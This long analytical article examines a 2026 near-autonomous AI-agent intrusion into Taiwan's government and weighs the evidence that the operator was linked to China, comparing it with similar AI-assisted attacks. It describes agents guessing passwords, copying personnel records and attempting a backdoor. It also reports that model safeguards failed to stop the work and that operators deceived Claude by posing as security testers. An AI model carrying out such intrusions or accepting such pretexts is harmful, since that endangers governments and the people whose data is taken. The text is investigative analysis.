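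In one episode, the agents followed a link to the public manual for the government's shared login system, downloaded the sample programs that came with it and searched them for flaws. Dream called this a fully autonomous decision, according to Tenable. Nothing the agents found in the samples got them into a live system.

The agents also checked one another's work. SecureWorld reports that a finding counted as confirmed only after six rounds of verification, and that the system threw out seven false alarms. The six rounds are described in the logs as independent, but this is an overstatement, because agents that run on the same software, and perhaps the same AI model, are liable to make the same mistakes.

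Before the agents tried the 85 accounts on internal systems, the system estimated a 99 per cent chance of success. This forecast seems to have been about whether the route would work, and one success can't show that 99 per cent was a better estimate than 80 per cent. SecureWorld treats the forecast as validated because 98.8 per cent of the accounts got through, but that share seems to measure something different from what was forecast.

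The safeguards built into the underlying AI model did not stop the work.

Every confirmed way in was a familiar kind of flaw, and Dream's report contains no zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Collin Hogue-Spears, a director at the security company Black Duck, told TechRadar that the agents "invented nothing new".

The ministry's July bulletin also describes familiar faults, but its three (SQL injection, path traversal and arbitrary file download) are not among the confirmed entry points that Hogue-Spears and Lagonsin list from Dream's research. One of the seven false alarms was a suspected SQL injection that turned out to be an email server responding too slowly. The summaries of Dream's report also don't mention a break-in at a cloud service, where the data leak occurred according to the bulletin.

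This mismatch is a reason not to treat the bulletin as confirmation of the details in Dream's account, but it does not mean that there were two unrelated attacks. The bulletin covers a whole month and a number of websites, while the archive covers four days. The hackers may have used other methods after 4 July, or against sites that do not appear in the files.

### What the hackers breached and what they only scanned

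Scanning a system means sending it requests and checking the responses for signs of a weakness. Scans happen constantly, and a scan alone doesn't give the attacker access to anything private. The table groups the agents' targets by how far Dream says the agents got.

| Target | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 21 connected government systems | Mapped them, and got into some |
| 85 employee accounts | Obtained working passwords |
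| Personnel records | Copied at least 2,564 |
| A government web application | Tried to install a backdoor; Dream's report is inconsistent about whether they succeeded |
| A nuclear safety agency, a government email system, technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies | Scanned them for weaknesses |

Press reports were most often wrong about the last row. CyberScoop quotes Dream as writing that the attacker expanded the operation to these organisations, "scanning them all in parallel". Blanchard and Satter likewise report that the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. But SETN reported in a headline that hackers had broken into the agency, and both TechRadar and Paganini described it as "hit". CPO Magazine went further and presented the scanned organisations as the main targets, writing that the victims "appear to be" the nuclear safety agency, energy companies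 and government suppliers.

Lagonsin, working from Dream's press material, wrote that the campaign had "moved into" the nuclear agency and the energy companies. If that phrase came from Dream, the company overstated its research in its publicity.

None of these accounts describes anything stolen from the nuclear agency or an energy company. That would help explain why the ministry spoke only of government agencies, since a company that hackers had merely scanned would have had no break-in to report. The hackers could still have used the scans to decide where to try next, but the files end on 4 July, so they cannot show whether anyone went back.

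Accounts conflict on whether the agents installed a working backdoor, a hidden way back into a system that would let whoever installed it return after the original hole was closed. Lagonsin reports that the agents established lasting access to a government web application. But Hogue-Spears found that the summary of Dream's report claims the agents installed backdoors, while its step-by-step account describes a login requirement blocking the program that would have served as one. The detailed account is usually more reliable, so it would be unwise to assume that the hackers gained lasting access.

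Some retellings also misstate several of the numbers. The figure of 85 refers to accounts, not websites. The two are easy to confuse because the opening lines of the Financial Times story, which OODA Loop reproduces, and the headline of Focus Taiwan's report both mention compromised "government websites". The figure of 21 refers to systems the agents mapped, not systems they broke into.

Dream counted up to eight agents at a time, whereas TechRadar wrote that the attack used eight open-source AI models. Eight agents can all run on a single model. Hogue-Spears points out that Dream's report does not identify the model. Hermes and OpenClaw are programs that direct a model, so finding them does not show which model the attack used.

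SETN reported that the hackers deployed 81 agents, a figure that appears in none of the other reports. It could be a misprint for eight or a running total, since twelve waves of up to eight agents could total as many as 96.

### How autonomous the attack was

Dream called the operation a "near-autonomous attack", but many reports dropped the "near". SecureWorld's headline called it the first confirmed "fully autonomous" attack on a government, although the article refers to "minimal human steering". Liu attributes the description "fully autonomous" to experts. The Taipei Times still called it a "fully AI autonomous attack" on 21 August, eight days after the ministry had described a mixture of hackers' work and AI assistance.

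Nobody seriously disputes that people did a lot of work before the attack. Cris Thomas of Semgrep concluded that it was "not totally 100% autonomous" because people chose the target and objective. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, added that people had assembled the system, and Tenable chose the term "near-autonomous" partly for those reasons. Dream's post also says that an attack system of this quality takes careful adjustment and tuning, and more work than "just" running a model.

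The main disagreement is about what people did once the agents were running. Dream wrote that the attackers built the system to "adapt mid-operation without human intervention". That describes what the system could do, and someone may have intervened anyway. An operator could easily have read the results and given new orders during the breaks between the twelve waves. CPO Magazine reports that the agents applied the lessons of each wave to the next without human help. If that is right, an operator had little to do except watch. The archive's status reports suggest that a person was meant to read them, but agents also write notes for other agents.

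The ministry described the hackers' own role too vaguely to establish how autonomous the attack was. If the hackers also broke into systems by hand, it was less autonomous than Dream believed.

Neither Dream nor the ministry could easily measure how much of the intrusion people carried out themselves. Dream had the agents' files, but a person typing commands on another computer might have left no trace in them. The ministry had the government's systems, but according to Hogue-Spears, the agents' activity would look like a security scan in ordinary logs. It would be hard to tell from that evidence whether a program or a person was acting, especially if the person also used automated tools.

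On balance, "near-autonomous" is the fairest label. The agents appear to have chosen most of the steps, including which routes to abandon. People chose the target, the goal and the tools, so "fully autonomous" is wrong if it means that no person directed the attack.

The claim that it was the first such attack also needs qualifying. The American AI company Anthropic said in late 2025 that it had stopped the first autonomous cyber espionage campaign, although researchers noted that people had done a significant part of that work too, CyberScoop reports. Dream's supporters can claim that this is the first publicly known case of a largely autonomous attack that got into a government's systems. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd thinks there were earlier ones, and told SecureWorld that this was "the first one we've heard about".

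### One company's evidence

Dream has a commercial interest in how governments see this attack. Shalev Hulio, who had earlier co-founded the spyware maker NSO Group, founded Dream in 2023 with the former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz and Gil Dolev. It works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and employs about 350 people, according to Lagonsin. Amir Becker, its chief business and strategy officer, said governments "simply aren't ready" for the threat from autonomous AI, which may well be true but is also an argument Dream would make to a customer.

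Dream is unlikely to have invented the attack. The company depends on governments' trust and would risk a lot by making up a break-in at one of them, especially when the victim could check. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry. If Hogue-Spears has read the report correctly, the backdoors are an example, because the more dramatic version appears in the summary, the part busy readers see.

Outsiders have had little chance to check Dream's findings. The company declined to share its data with Reuters, and Tenable wrote in August that no other organisation had published an analysis of the archive. Dream's report also leaves out details that security companies usually provide so that others can test their findings. According to Hogue-Spears, it contains no indicators, which are traces such as network addresses that defenders can look for in their own logs, and no hashes, which are short codes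 calculated from a file's contents that would let anyone with a copy confirm it is the same file.

Dream has good reasons to keep the archive private, since it contains passwords and the personal details of government employees. Those reasons apply much less to hashes, which don't reveal a file's contents. Publishing the network addresses of the attacked systems would have identified the government that Dream had refused to name, but publishing the addresses the attackers used would not necessarily have done so.

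Experts from Bugcrowd, TokenCore and other security companies commented in the press on Dream's report, and none said they had examined the files. Their agreement shows that people who know the field find the account plausible, but it adds no evidence about what happened in Taiwan.

The ministry's confirmation may not be fully independent of Dream's findings. Lagonsin reports that Dream said it had notified the affected government bodies through national computer emergency response channels. In Taiwan, such a message could easily have gone to the National Institute of Cyber Security. If it named OpenClaw and Hermes, the ministry may have learned of the two programs from Dream. The affected agencies' own unpublished records would be a better check, because the agencies can see which accounts the intruders used and which files they copied.

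## The clues that point to China

According to Lagonsin, Dream's published research described a "Chinese-language operator" but did not link the campaign to any state or named group.

Dream made a slightly stronger claim to the Financial Times. According to Focus Taiwan's summary of the newspaper's story, the researchers' evidence suggested that the operators were "likely connected to China". The Central News Agency, which runs Focus Taiwan, used a stronger phrase (極可能, "very likely") in its Chinese dispatch on Newtalk. Both versions are based on the same English article, so the difference probably comes from the translation. Paganini quotes a sentence from the Financial Times article that refers to "Suspected Chinese hackers".

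These phrases do not all mean the same thing. Someone who writes Chinese may live in Singapore or Vancouver, and a "connection" to China could mean citizenship, an address or an employer there. As the table shows, some later reports were much firmer about the link to China.

| Who | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry, in 謝's report | Signs of an overseas source | The attack came from outside Taiwan |
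| Dream, in Lagonsin's report | "Chinese-language operator" | The operator's language |
| Dream's researchers, in Focus Taiwan's report | "likely connected to China" | The operator probably has some tie to China |
| The Financial Times | "Suspected Chinese hackers" | The operators may be Chinese |
| CPO Magazine | "someone in the country" managed the agents | The operator was in China |
| TechRadar | "China launched" the attack | The Chinese state was responsible |

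All of these statements except the ministry's are based on Dream's research. TechRadar cites nothing that would justify blaming the state, and its own article reports that Dream did not tie the attack to any specific group.

### Simplified and traditional Chinese

The main clue is that the attackers' files were written in simplified Chinese characters. Mainland China simplified many characters in the 1950s, changing 國 ("country"), for example, to 国. Singapore and Chinese-language schools in Malaysia also use simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau kept the traditional ones.

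Dream found simplified characters in the operation's internal communications and traditional characters in the stolen data. Many reports presented the contrast as a single clue pointing to China, but Hogue-Spears of Black Duck objected in TechRadar that "only half of it points at the attacker". That half is the simplified script in the internal communications. The stolen files are in traditional characters because Taiwanese officials write that way, so their script helps identify the victim but would be the same whoever stole them.

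SecureWorld instead reports that the traditional characters appear in the operation's own "target-facing analysis", which would mean that the attackers or their agents wrote some traditional Chinese themselves. An agent might have copied the script of the website it was studying, or the operator might have been comfortable with both scripts, which would better fit someone from Taiwan or Hong Kong. Hogue-Spears took the other version from Chinese-language press coverage, so that version isn't an independent reading of the files.

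The value of the simplified Chinese text as evidence also depends on who wrote it. Reports call it internal communications, internal documents or status reports, without distinguishing what a person typed from what an AI agent generated. An AI model usually answers in the language of its instructions, so status reports in simplified Chinese suggest that the operator wrote in it or at least wanted to read it. But most Chinese text online is simplified, and models can switch to it even when the user writes in traditional characters. Instructions typed by a person would be much better evidence.

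Vocabulary would also be a clue. The usual word for software is 软件 on the mainland and 軟體 in Taiwan, and a program that converts one script into the other may keep the original word choice. Dream called its work a linguistic analysis and may well have examined vocabulary, but press accounts mention only the script.

The simplified script is a fairly good clue to the operator's background. More than a billion people live in mainland China, compared with a few million Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia, and the mainland has far more people with a reason to attack Taiwan's government. The other explanations are a Chinese speaker living abroad, a Taiwanese person who chose to write in simplified characters, a quirk of the AI model, or a false flag. A false flag would be very easy, since one line of instructions could make every agent write its reports in simplified Chinese.

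OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* calls the evidence "strong" and says the attackers "spoke simplified Chinese", but simplified Chinese is a writing system, and the files don't show what anyone spoke. Liu reports a more careful judgment from unnamed experts, who saw a high probability that the instigator, "whether public or private", had a link to China. That wording rightly leaves open who sponsored the attack, since army officers, contractors and students in mainland China all write in simplified characters.

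### The choice of targets

The targets are the second clue. Tenable writes that the attackers went from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency and then to the energy sector, and that this sequence matches documented Chinese intelligence priorities in Taiwan. Hogue-Spears also thought the targets were consistent with what China would want to collect.

The National Security Bureau's report on Chinese cyberattacks in 2025 supports part of this comparison. According to NewKerala's *China's AI-Powered Cyber Barrage Targets Taiwan's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Taiwanese officials named five Chinese state-backed groups (BlackTech, Flax Typhoon, Mustang Panda, APT41 and UNC3886) and said they had repeatedly got into organisations in energy, health care, communications and high technology. Chinese hackers had also broken into intermediaries to steal information and gain a deeper foothold.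 The energy companies and government suppliers in the July attack fit that description well. (NewKerala carried an Indian news agency's summary of an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, so its version of the report is some way from the original.)

A list of justice ministry employees would also interest a foreign intelligence service. Even names and departments can help it decide whom to recruit or deceive. The ministry's Investigation Bureau hunts Chinese spies, but no public account specifies whether the stolen records included its staff.

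A criminal would have had less use for the records alone. In the 2023 case, the seller wanted US$5,000 for data on some 23 million people, and at that rate 2,564 records would sell for less than a dollar. The 85 working passwords would have been more useful, because criminals buy and sell access to large organisations, often to hold their data to ransom. Energy companies can be attractive victims for the same reason. None of the reports mentions a ransom demand or an offer to sell the data, which slightly favours espionage. However, only about six weeks passed before Dream published its findings, and a private sale might never have become public.

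The records may also have been stolen because they helped with the break-in itself. CPO Magazine reports that the agents found a system that required no login, copied employee records from it, and used the names to guess passwords. Lagonsin adds that the passwords followed a predictable pattern based on employee numbers. Even an attacker with no interest in the justice ministry would therefore have had good reason to take the records.

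The targeting of the nuclear agency and the energy companies is a weaker clue than it seems. Dream wrote, in the passage that CyberScoop quotes, that the agents scanned them at the same time. If that is right, the attack did not progress from one to the other in the way Tenable describes.

It is also unclear who chose the targets. Tenable writes that the agents decided when to expand into new sectors, but it quotes Kevin Surace of TokenCore as saying that people selected the targets. Both accounts could be right if people picked the first target and the agents found the rest. CPO Magazine reports that the attackers ordered the agents to keep ranking targets by value. An AI model asked to find valuable targets in Taiwan might well suggest the nuclear regulator and the power industry no matter who asked, so the list may reflect the model's general knowledge more than the operator's interests.

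The remaining clue is the choice of Taiwan's government as a target. The attack took considerable work, and whoever carried it out made no visible attempt to make money from it. That fits Chinese espionage better than ordinary crime, but it would also fit a hacker with political motives or one who wanted to test a new system on a difficult target.

### 2.63 million attacks a day

Most reports on the July attack mention how often China launches cyberattacks on Taiwan. In January the National Security Bureau said that Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan's critical infrastructure had averaged 2.63 million a day in 2025, up 6 per cent on the year before, according to Reuters. NewKerala puts the increase since 2023, when Taiwan began releasing such figures, at 113 per cent. TechRadar gives the daily average less precisely, as 2.5 million, and Liu applies the figure to Taiwan as a whole, although it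 covers only critical infrastructure.

The press accounts don't explain what the Bureau counts as one attack or how it decides that an attack is Chinese. Its total works out at about thirty attacks a second, or some 960 million a year, so almost all of them must be failed attempts. Government agencies, which are a different set of organisations, reported only 83 real incidents in July 2026. The Bureau's total presumably includes scans, password guesses and floods of traffic meant to overload a website, any of which could add thousands to the count within minutes.

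No team of analysts could investigate thirty attacks a second, so software must do most of the sorting. It probably compares network addresses and technical patterns with those already associated with Chinese hackers. If it relies mainly on addresses, it will count a Brazilian criminal who rents a server in Guangzhou as Chinese, and miss a Chinese group working through a hijacked computer in Osaka. The total would then depend more on which machines the attacks came from than on who sent them or for whom.

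Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs instead groups the statistics in its report on cybersecurity in 2025, *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026), by type of evidence or activity. The chapter on threats to government covers shared warnings, malicious emails, exercises and audits, among other categories. The chapter on global trends has a heading for state-backed hackers.

Even a perfect count of Chinese attacks would be weak evidence about the July attack, because the relevant figure is China's share of comparable attacks. Suppose Taiwanese agencies suffer 100 serious break-ins a year. If Chinese state groups carry out 80 of them, an investigator who knows nothing else about a new case should put the chance that a Chinese state group was responsible at 80 per cent. If they carry out 30, the chance is 30 per cent. The Bureau's figure is compatible with either share, since it mostly counts failed attempts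 and leaves out attacks from everywhere else.

Even a reliable share would be only a starting point, because it would apply equally to every break-in that year, including the 20 or 70 that somebody else carried out. Only evidence from the case itself could show whether this break-in was one of those.

The Bureau also reported that attacks rose around Chinese military drills, major political events in Taiwan and senior officials' trips abroad, so an intrusion timed to such an event would look more like state work. None of the reports on the July attack connects 1–4 July with an event of this kind. A technical link to one of the five named groups would be much stronger evidence, but Dream didn't report one.

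### Tools that anyone can download

Investigators often link a new attack to a known group by the software used in it. Hacking groups write malicious programs, keep them for years and sometimes share them with a few partners. If an unusual piece of code turns up in two break-ins, the same people may well be behind both.

Lawfare describes a recent case of this kind. The security company Bitdefender studied an espionage campaign against governments in Central Asia and found seven families of remote access tools, which let a hacker control a computer from a distance. One group, which Bitdefender called SilkParasite, had created all seven, and five were new to researchers. This code gave Bitdefender much more evidence than is public in the Taiwanese case, but the company still had only medium confidence that the group was connected to China.

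The attackers in July built their system around OpenClaw and Hermes, but neither program helps much in identifying their country. Nous Research, a New York company, released Hermes in February 2026, and the program has since overtaken OpenClaw on one ranking of daily use, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, now works for the American company OpenAI.

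OpenClaw is popular in China. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the country's biggest cloud companies had all adopted it or a version of it, and that the city of Wuxi was offering up to 5 million yuan (about US$730,000) for advances in robotics and industry that used it. A Chinese hacker could easily have come across the program, but so could a hacker almost anywhere else.

The Taipei Times reported the same month that the Chinese government had also restricted OpenClaw's use in its own agencies and in companies. This is at most very weak evidence against a state operation. The government imposed the restriction because of security risks in ordinary offices, and a hacking unit could run the program on separate machines.

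Shared tools can make unrelated attackers look alike, so an investigator who groups attacks by method could wrongly attribute them to one group. Tenable compared the July operator with two others, a Chinese-speaking individual who had also used Hermes and an extortionist it calls JADEPUFFER. It found no connection between the three, but their abilities looked strikingly similar. Tenable attributes this to the free tools, which it says "impose a common operational template" on whoever uses them.

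Skill has also become a weaker clue. A complex attack on many government systems used to suggest a state, because few others could pay for the people and the time. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* argues that cheap AI tools put a state's resources within reach of almost anyone. Dream's Amir Becker made a similar point to promote the company's findings, telling Lagonsin's publication that such an operation once required a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work. If Becker is right, the complexity of the July attack is weak evidence that a state was behind it. Dream's remark that the system needed careful tuning suggests that the attack still took skill, though a skilled individual could presumably have done the tuning.

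The tools may still offer some clues. OpenClaw and Hermes are public, but the attackers added their own scoring system for choosing between routes, and they must have written instructions for the agents. If the same scoring code or unusual wording appeared in another attack, it could link the two, much as shared malware does. Other companies would need samples from the archive to look for a match.

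### Evidence that nobody has published

Dream left technical indicators out of its report, so outsiders can't check whether the attackers used servers that a known Chinese group had used before. A match would be useful but not conclusive, because hackers rent, share and steal servers. The backdoor that the agents tried to install might also resemble one from an earlier attack.

Somebody may have paid by card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency for the servers used in the attack. A hosting company might have the customer's name and the IP address they logged in from. No public account of the July attack mentions payments.

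Working hours are another traditional clue. If hackers are active from nine to six Beijing time and stop for Chinese public holidays, they probably have office jobs in China. AI agents weaken this clue because, as Trey Ford of Bugcrowd noted in SecureWorld, an agent "never stops working". But the operator still had to sleep, and the start times of the twelve waves might show when a person was giving instructions. That could help to rule out an operator in Europe or America, but it could not distinguish a mainland operator from a Taiwanese one, because mainland China and Taiwan are in the same time zone, as are Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore and Malaysia.

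The most useful missing detail might be which AI model the attackers used. If they used a commercial model over the internet, the company that runs it could have their account details, payment records and conversations. No provider would have these records if the attackers ran a model on their own computers. TechNadu reports that investigators could detect GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, only because the hackers used a commercial service that the provider monitored.

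Press reports suggest, but don't establish, that the July attackers did not use a closed commercial model. CyberScoop refers to open-source models, but Lagonsin writes of "public AI models", which could include a paid service open to anyone.

Identifying the model would also help in judging the language clue. If the model writes simplified Chinese by default, the language of the status reports would be weaker evidence about the operator. A model from a Chinese company would prove little, since hackers all over the world can download Chinese models.

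Dream and the ministry may each have some of this evidence, and it could make the case against a Chinese operator stronger or weaker than it looks in public.

### Taiwanese analysts and Beijing's silence

Taiwanese experts have said little in public about who was responsible. Liu interviewed Kenny Huang, chair of the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the island's internet domain names. Huang believed this was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government and said no country was prepared yet for such attacks. Liu does not quote Huang on the attackers' identity, and it's unclear whether Huang was among the unnamed experts who suspected a link to China.

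Shen Ming-shih of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a think tank that Taiwan's government funds, said in January that Chinese hacking now relied more on AI-driven automation than on individual hackers, according to NewKerala. The July attack would fit that description. But Shen was speaking about China's abilities in general, six months before the attack, and others had access to the same tools.

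China does not appear to have responded to this case. The Chinese authorities did not answer the Financial Times, according to Newtalk, and Reuters got no immediate reply from the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with Taiwan. CNN also contacted that office, the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, and its report includes no answer from any of them.

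Chinese officials' silence is not evidence of guilt. Beijing routinely denies hacking, so readers would have learned little from another denial. The officials had only hours to reply before the first articles appeared, and they had no accusation from Taiwan's government to answer, because the ministry's statement did not mention China.

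## Who the operator could have been

The public evidence about the operator consists of notes in simplified Chinese and a set of targets that would interest Beijing. Four kinds of operator would fit it. Staff of a Chinese state agency, such as an army or intelligence unit, may have run the agents themselves. An agency may have paid a contractor, either a private company or a freelancer, to run them. The operator may have been an independent hacker who writes Chinese, perhaps a nationalist who wanted to hurt Taiwan or a criminal looking for access to sell. Or the operator may have been an impostor who planted the Chinese text to implicate China.

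The possible operators differ mainly in who sponsored them. If the operator was a Chinese state agency or its contractor, the sponsor was the Chinese state. An independent hacker would have had no sponsor, even if officials in Beijing were pleased with the result. An impostor may have had a sponsor other than the Chinese state.

The categories overlap in practice. A freelancer might break into a ministry on a whim, offer the passwords to an intelligence officer a week later, and be working under contract by the end of the month. The files from the first four days would look the same either way.

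### Tenable's ranking

Tenable's August analysis is the most explicit public attempt to rank the possible explanations. Tenable thought the most likely operator was a "state-adjacent contractor" or a patriotic hacker (someone who attacks foreign targets out of nationalism, without orders). It ranked state sponsorship close behind and said it could not exclude it. It also considered a false flag but did not say where that ranked, though presumably it was last.

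Tenable's answer pairs the contractor with the patriotic hacker, who was not among the three explanations it set out to test. Only the contractor works for the state, so someone could accept Tenable's ranking and still not know whether Beijing ordered the attack. "State-adjacent" is also vague, since it could describe a company with a signed contract or one whose owner has friends in the security services.

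Tenable gave the ranking in one sentence, without a confidence level or an explanation. The rest of its analysis may explain the ranking. Apart from the AI agents, Tenable found nothing in the attack beyond what ordinary hackers do, and it noted that one person working alone had built a comparable system. Both findings make it more plausible that the operator was not a government unit.

But they don't make a government unit much less likely, because state hackers use ordinary tools too. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the American company Cisco, has described a Chinese-speaking group called UAT-7237 that broke into web infrastructure in Taiwan and relied heavily on open-source programs. Talos classes it as an advanced persistent threat, a label for skilled and patient groups that often work for states. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* describes Earth Krahang, a group that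 attacks governments and defence organisations around the world and that Trend Micro considers aligned with China. Earth Krahang used generative AI to improve publicly available attack code.

Tenable acknowledged that the attribution rests on Dream alone, so its ranking is a second opinion on the same evidence.

### Four comparable cases

Investigators have published accounts of several other attacks in which hackers used AI agents. Four involve Chinese-speaking or supposedly Chinese operators, and they show what kind of evidence is needed to link the traces of an attack to a person or a state.

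Investigators named a state in only one of the four cases. In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model, Claude, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. They counted roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

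Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, with several intrusions under way at once. It also found signs that the operators passed their access to other teams for longer-term work after collecting the intelligence they wanted. An intelligence service might well be organised like that, but criminal gangs also divide up their work, and none of these observations identifies a government. The full report does not explain how Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state or give a confidence level for the link, so readers have to take the attribution on trust.

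The Zhuhai case is at the other extreme, with a fairly detailed picture of one person and no state identified. In July 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker's own agent, a copy of Hermes, exposed the hacker by starting a file server in their home directory in response to a command. This put everything in the directory on the open internet, including access keys, target lists and a history of typed commands.

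Unit 42 states as fact that the hacker is based in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, although Tenable describes this as a moderate-confidence assessment. As support, Unit 42 cites the hacker's activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the hacker maintained a program that collects news of software flaws and sends alerts about them. This activity is good evidence of the hacker's interests and skills, but it does not explain how Unit 42 concluded that the hacker is based in Zhuhai.

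Unit 42 called the hacker opportunistic and did not suggest that anyone had ordered the attacks. The choice of victims supports this. The AI agents attacked systems inside China indiscriminately, which would be strange for a Chinese government unit. But the hacker also targeted a Malaysian government body by hand over several days, and took more care to hide. If Unit 42 had recovered only the files on Malaysia, the hacker might have looked much more like a spy.

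The case most like Taiwan's is from Thailand, where Hermes was also the main agent in an intrusion at the finance ministry. Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, and Bob Diachenko, a security researcher and journalist, traced the intrusion through three folders that the operator had left open on a server in Hong Kong (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026). They captured the folders between 9 and 13 July, the week after the activity in Dream's archive ends, and dated the start of the operation to the second half of June.

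They concluded, with low-to-medium confidence, that the operator speaks Chinese or knows the language very well. One of the operator's passwords contained the Chinese word for "thunder god", and the operator had a key for FOFA, a Chinese search engine for devices connected to the internet. The other clues were that the server was in Hong Kong, was running a remote-control program called VShell, and had been used in 2025 to control ShadowPad, a family of malicious software.

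The ShadowPad clue is weaker than it looks. Hunt.io and Diachenko write in the same report that a security certificate from the ShadowPad period is unrelated to the Thai operation. If different people were renting the server in 2025, its history shows little about who used it in 2026. The researchers also had no evidence for or against the operator having used VShell on the ministry. A low-to-medium confidence rating seems about right for the remaining evidence, and it applies only to the operator's language. They named no group, country or sponsor, even though the operator had prepared tools specifically for the ministry and had looked through folders containing personnel records.

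The Thai and Taiwanese attacks took place in the same month, used the same program, Hermes, and hit government victims, and the operator in each apparently used Chinese. No published research appears to connect them, and Hermes is so popular that its use in both attacks is weak evidence of a link. Hunt.io's index of open folders alone returned 575 hits for results files that Hermes had written. Hunt.io and Diachenko published the addresses of four servers and the hashes of several files, so Taiwan's agencies could check their own logs for the same servers. Outsiders can't make that comparison, because Dream published no addresses or hashes.

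The remaining case is a Chinese-speaking criminal group that Cisco Talos discovered in early 2026 and tracks as UAT-10147. Talos found the group after noticing that a hacked computer was in contact with a download server. That server, too, had an open folder. Talos assessed with moderate-to-high confidence that the group belongs to a new class of hackers who use AI agents to make money. Its crimes include data theft and search engine fraud, which involves tampering with other people's websites to push chosen pages up the search results.

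The files in this case revealed some of the operator's small habits. Somebody had split a list of about 170,000 web addresses into files of 10,000 and used the letter "w" for that number, which is 萬 (*wan*) in Chinese. One computer's username was a crude Chinese expression spelled in pinyin, the system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters that mainland schools teach. An AI model might write status reports in simplified Chinese by default, but it would be unlikely to choose an obscene username for its operator's computer. If Dream's archive contains anything comparable, it would be better evidence than the use of simplified Chinese.

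Cisco Talos could establish a motive because the group's tools had an obvious commercial use. It was less sure about individuals, linking some of the fraud software to a developer known as "xshen" with only medium confidence, based on traces left in the code.

The table compares the four cases with the July attack on Taiwan.

| Case | What investigators had | What they concluded | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
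| GTG-1002 | Claude accounts and requests | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Not given in the full report |
| Zhuhai | An exposed home directory, aliases and GitHub activity | One Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai | Stated as fact, or moderate according to Tenable |
| Thai finance ministry | Three open folders and the server's history | A speaker of Chinese, or someone very familiar with it | Low to medium |
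| UAT-10147 | An open folder and fraud software | A Chinese-speaking group that wants money | Moderate to high |
| Taiwan | An archive found online | A Chinese-language operator, probably connected with China | None reported |

In all three cases based on recovered files, investigators learned something about the operator but did not name a sponsor, though two of the operators may not have had one. Dream's caution about naming a state is still normal for this kind of evidence. The reports that blamed Beijing for the July attack went further than researchers did with similar clues in Thailand.

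The cases also cast some doubt on the false flag theory. Hackers who use AI agents often seem to expose their files by accident, so the discovery of the archive is not suspicious in itself, even though leaving it online would be a good way for an impostor framing China to make sure somebody found the evidence.

Four cases are far too few to show how often such an operator is a state, and they aren't a random sample. Researchers who search for open folders will mostly find careless hackers, and a disciplined intelligence unit may be less likely to leave a folder open.

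### What an AI company can see

Of these investigators, only Anthropic supplied the AI model, so it had evidence that no security company could get from a folder of files.

A recovered folder contains only what the operator left in it, and the operator may have deleted, edited or planted files. The Zhuhai hacker had emptied several folders before Unit 42 arrived, and a deleted list had contained an unknown number of further targets. An AI company keeps its own record of each request, including the time and the account, which the hacker can't change afterwards. The company can also watch an attack in progress and compare accounts.

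The AI provider can also tell people and agents apart more easily than Dream, which can't be sure which notes in its archive a person typed. Anthropic used the speed, volume and pattern of requests to estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. An investigator can learn from the timing of those reviews when the person was awake, and from the instructions how the person writes. To keep up a false flag, an impostor would have to stay in character in every message, and probably when opening and paying for the account.

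The Zhuhai case shows the difference because Unit 42 and OpenAI both investigated the same hacker. The hacker had set up Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, not to store its responses locally, and Unit 42 found no Codex conversations on the server. Unit 42 could see that the hacker had prepared Codex for use but could not verify what the hacker did with it. The local setting did not affect OpenAI's own logs. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believes the hacker used before Unit 42 contacted it.

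A provider can learn only so much about an operation. The Zhuhai hacker reached both Codex and Anthropic's programming tool through a reseller's server, which makes it harder to trace a request to a person. Users can also lie in their prompts. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had visibility only into the use of Claude. The Zhuhai folder covered the hacker's use of several companies' tools, along with attacks carried out by hand, so no single provider could have assembled the same information.

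A provider's conclusions are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic can't easily publish customers' account details, and its report on GTG-1002 contains less evidence about the operators' identity than Hunt.io's report gives for a much more tentative attribution. Anthropic may well have had better evidence that justified its firmer conclusion, but the public can't tell.

No AI company appears to have published anything about accounts behind the July attack on Taiwan. If the operator used a Chinese company's service, as the Zhuhai hacker did with DeepSeek, records of that use exist, but Taiwan would have little hope of getting them. Taiwan might be able to get such records if the operator used an American service, even through a reseller.

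Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The cases here only partly support that. Agents remove some clues, such as a person's typing rhythm, but they also record what they do, and in Zhuhai an agent published its owner's files. For now, investigators may be getting more evidence about what hackers did and less about who they are.

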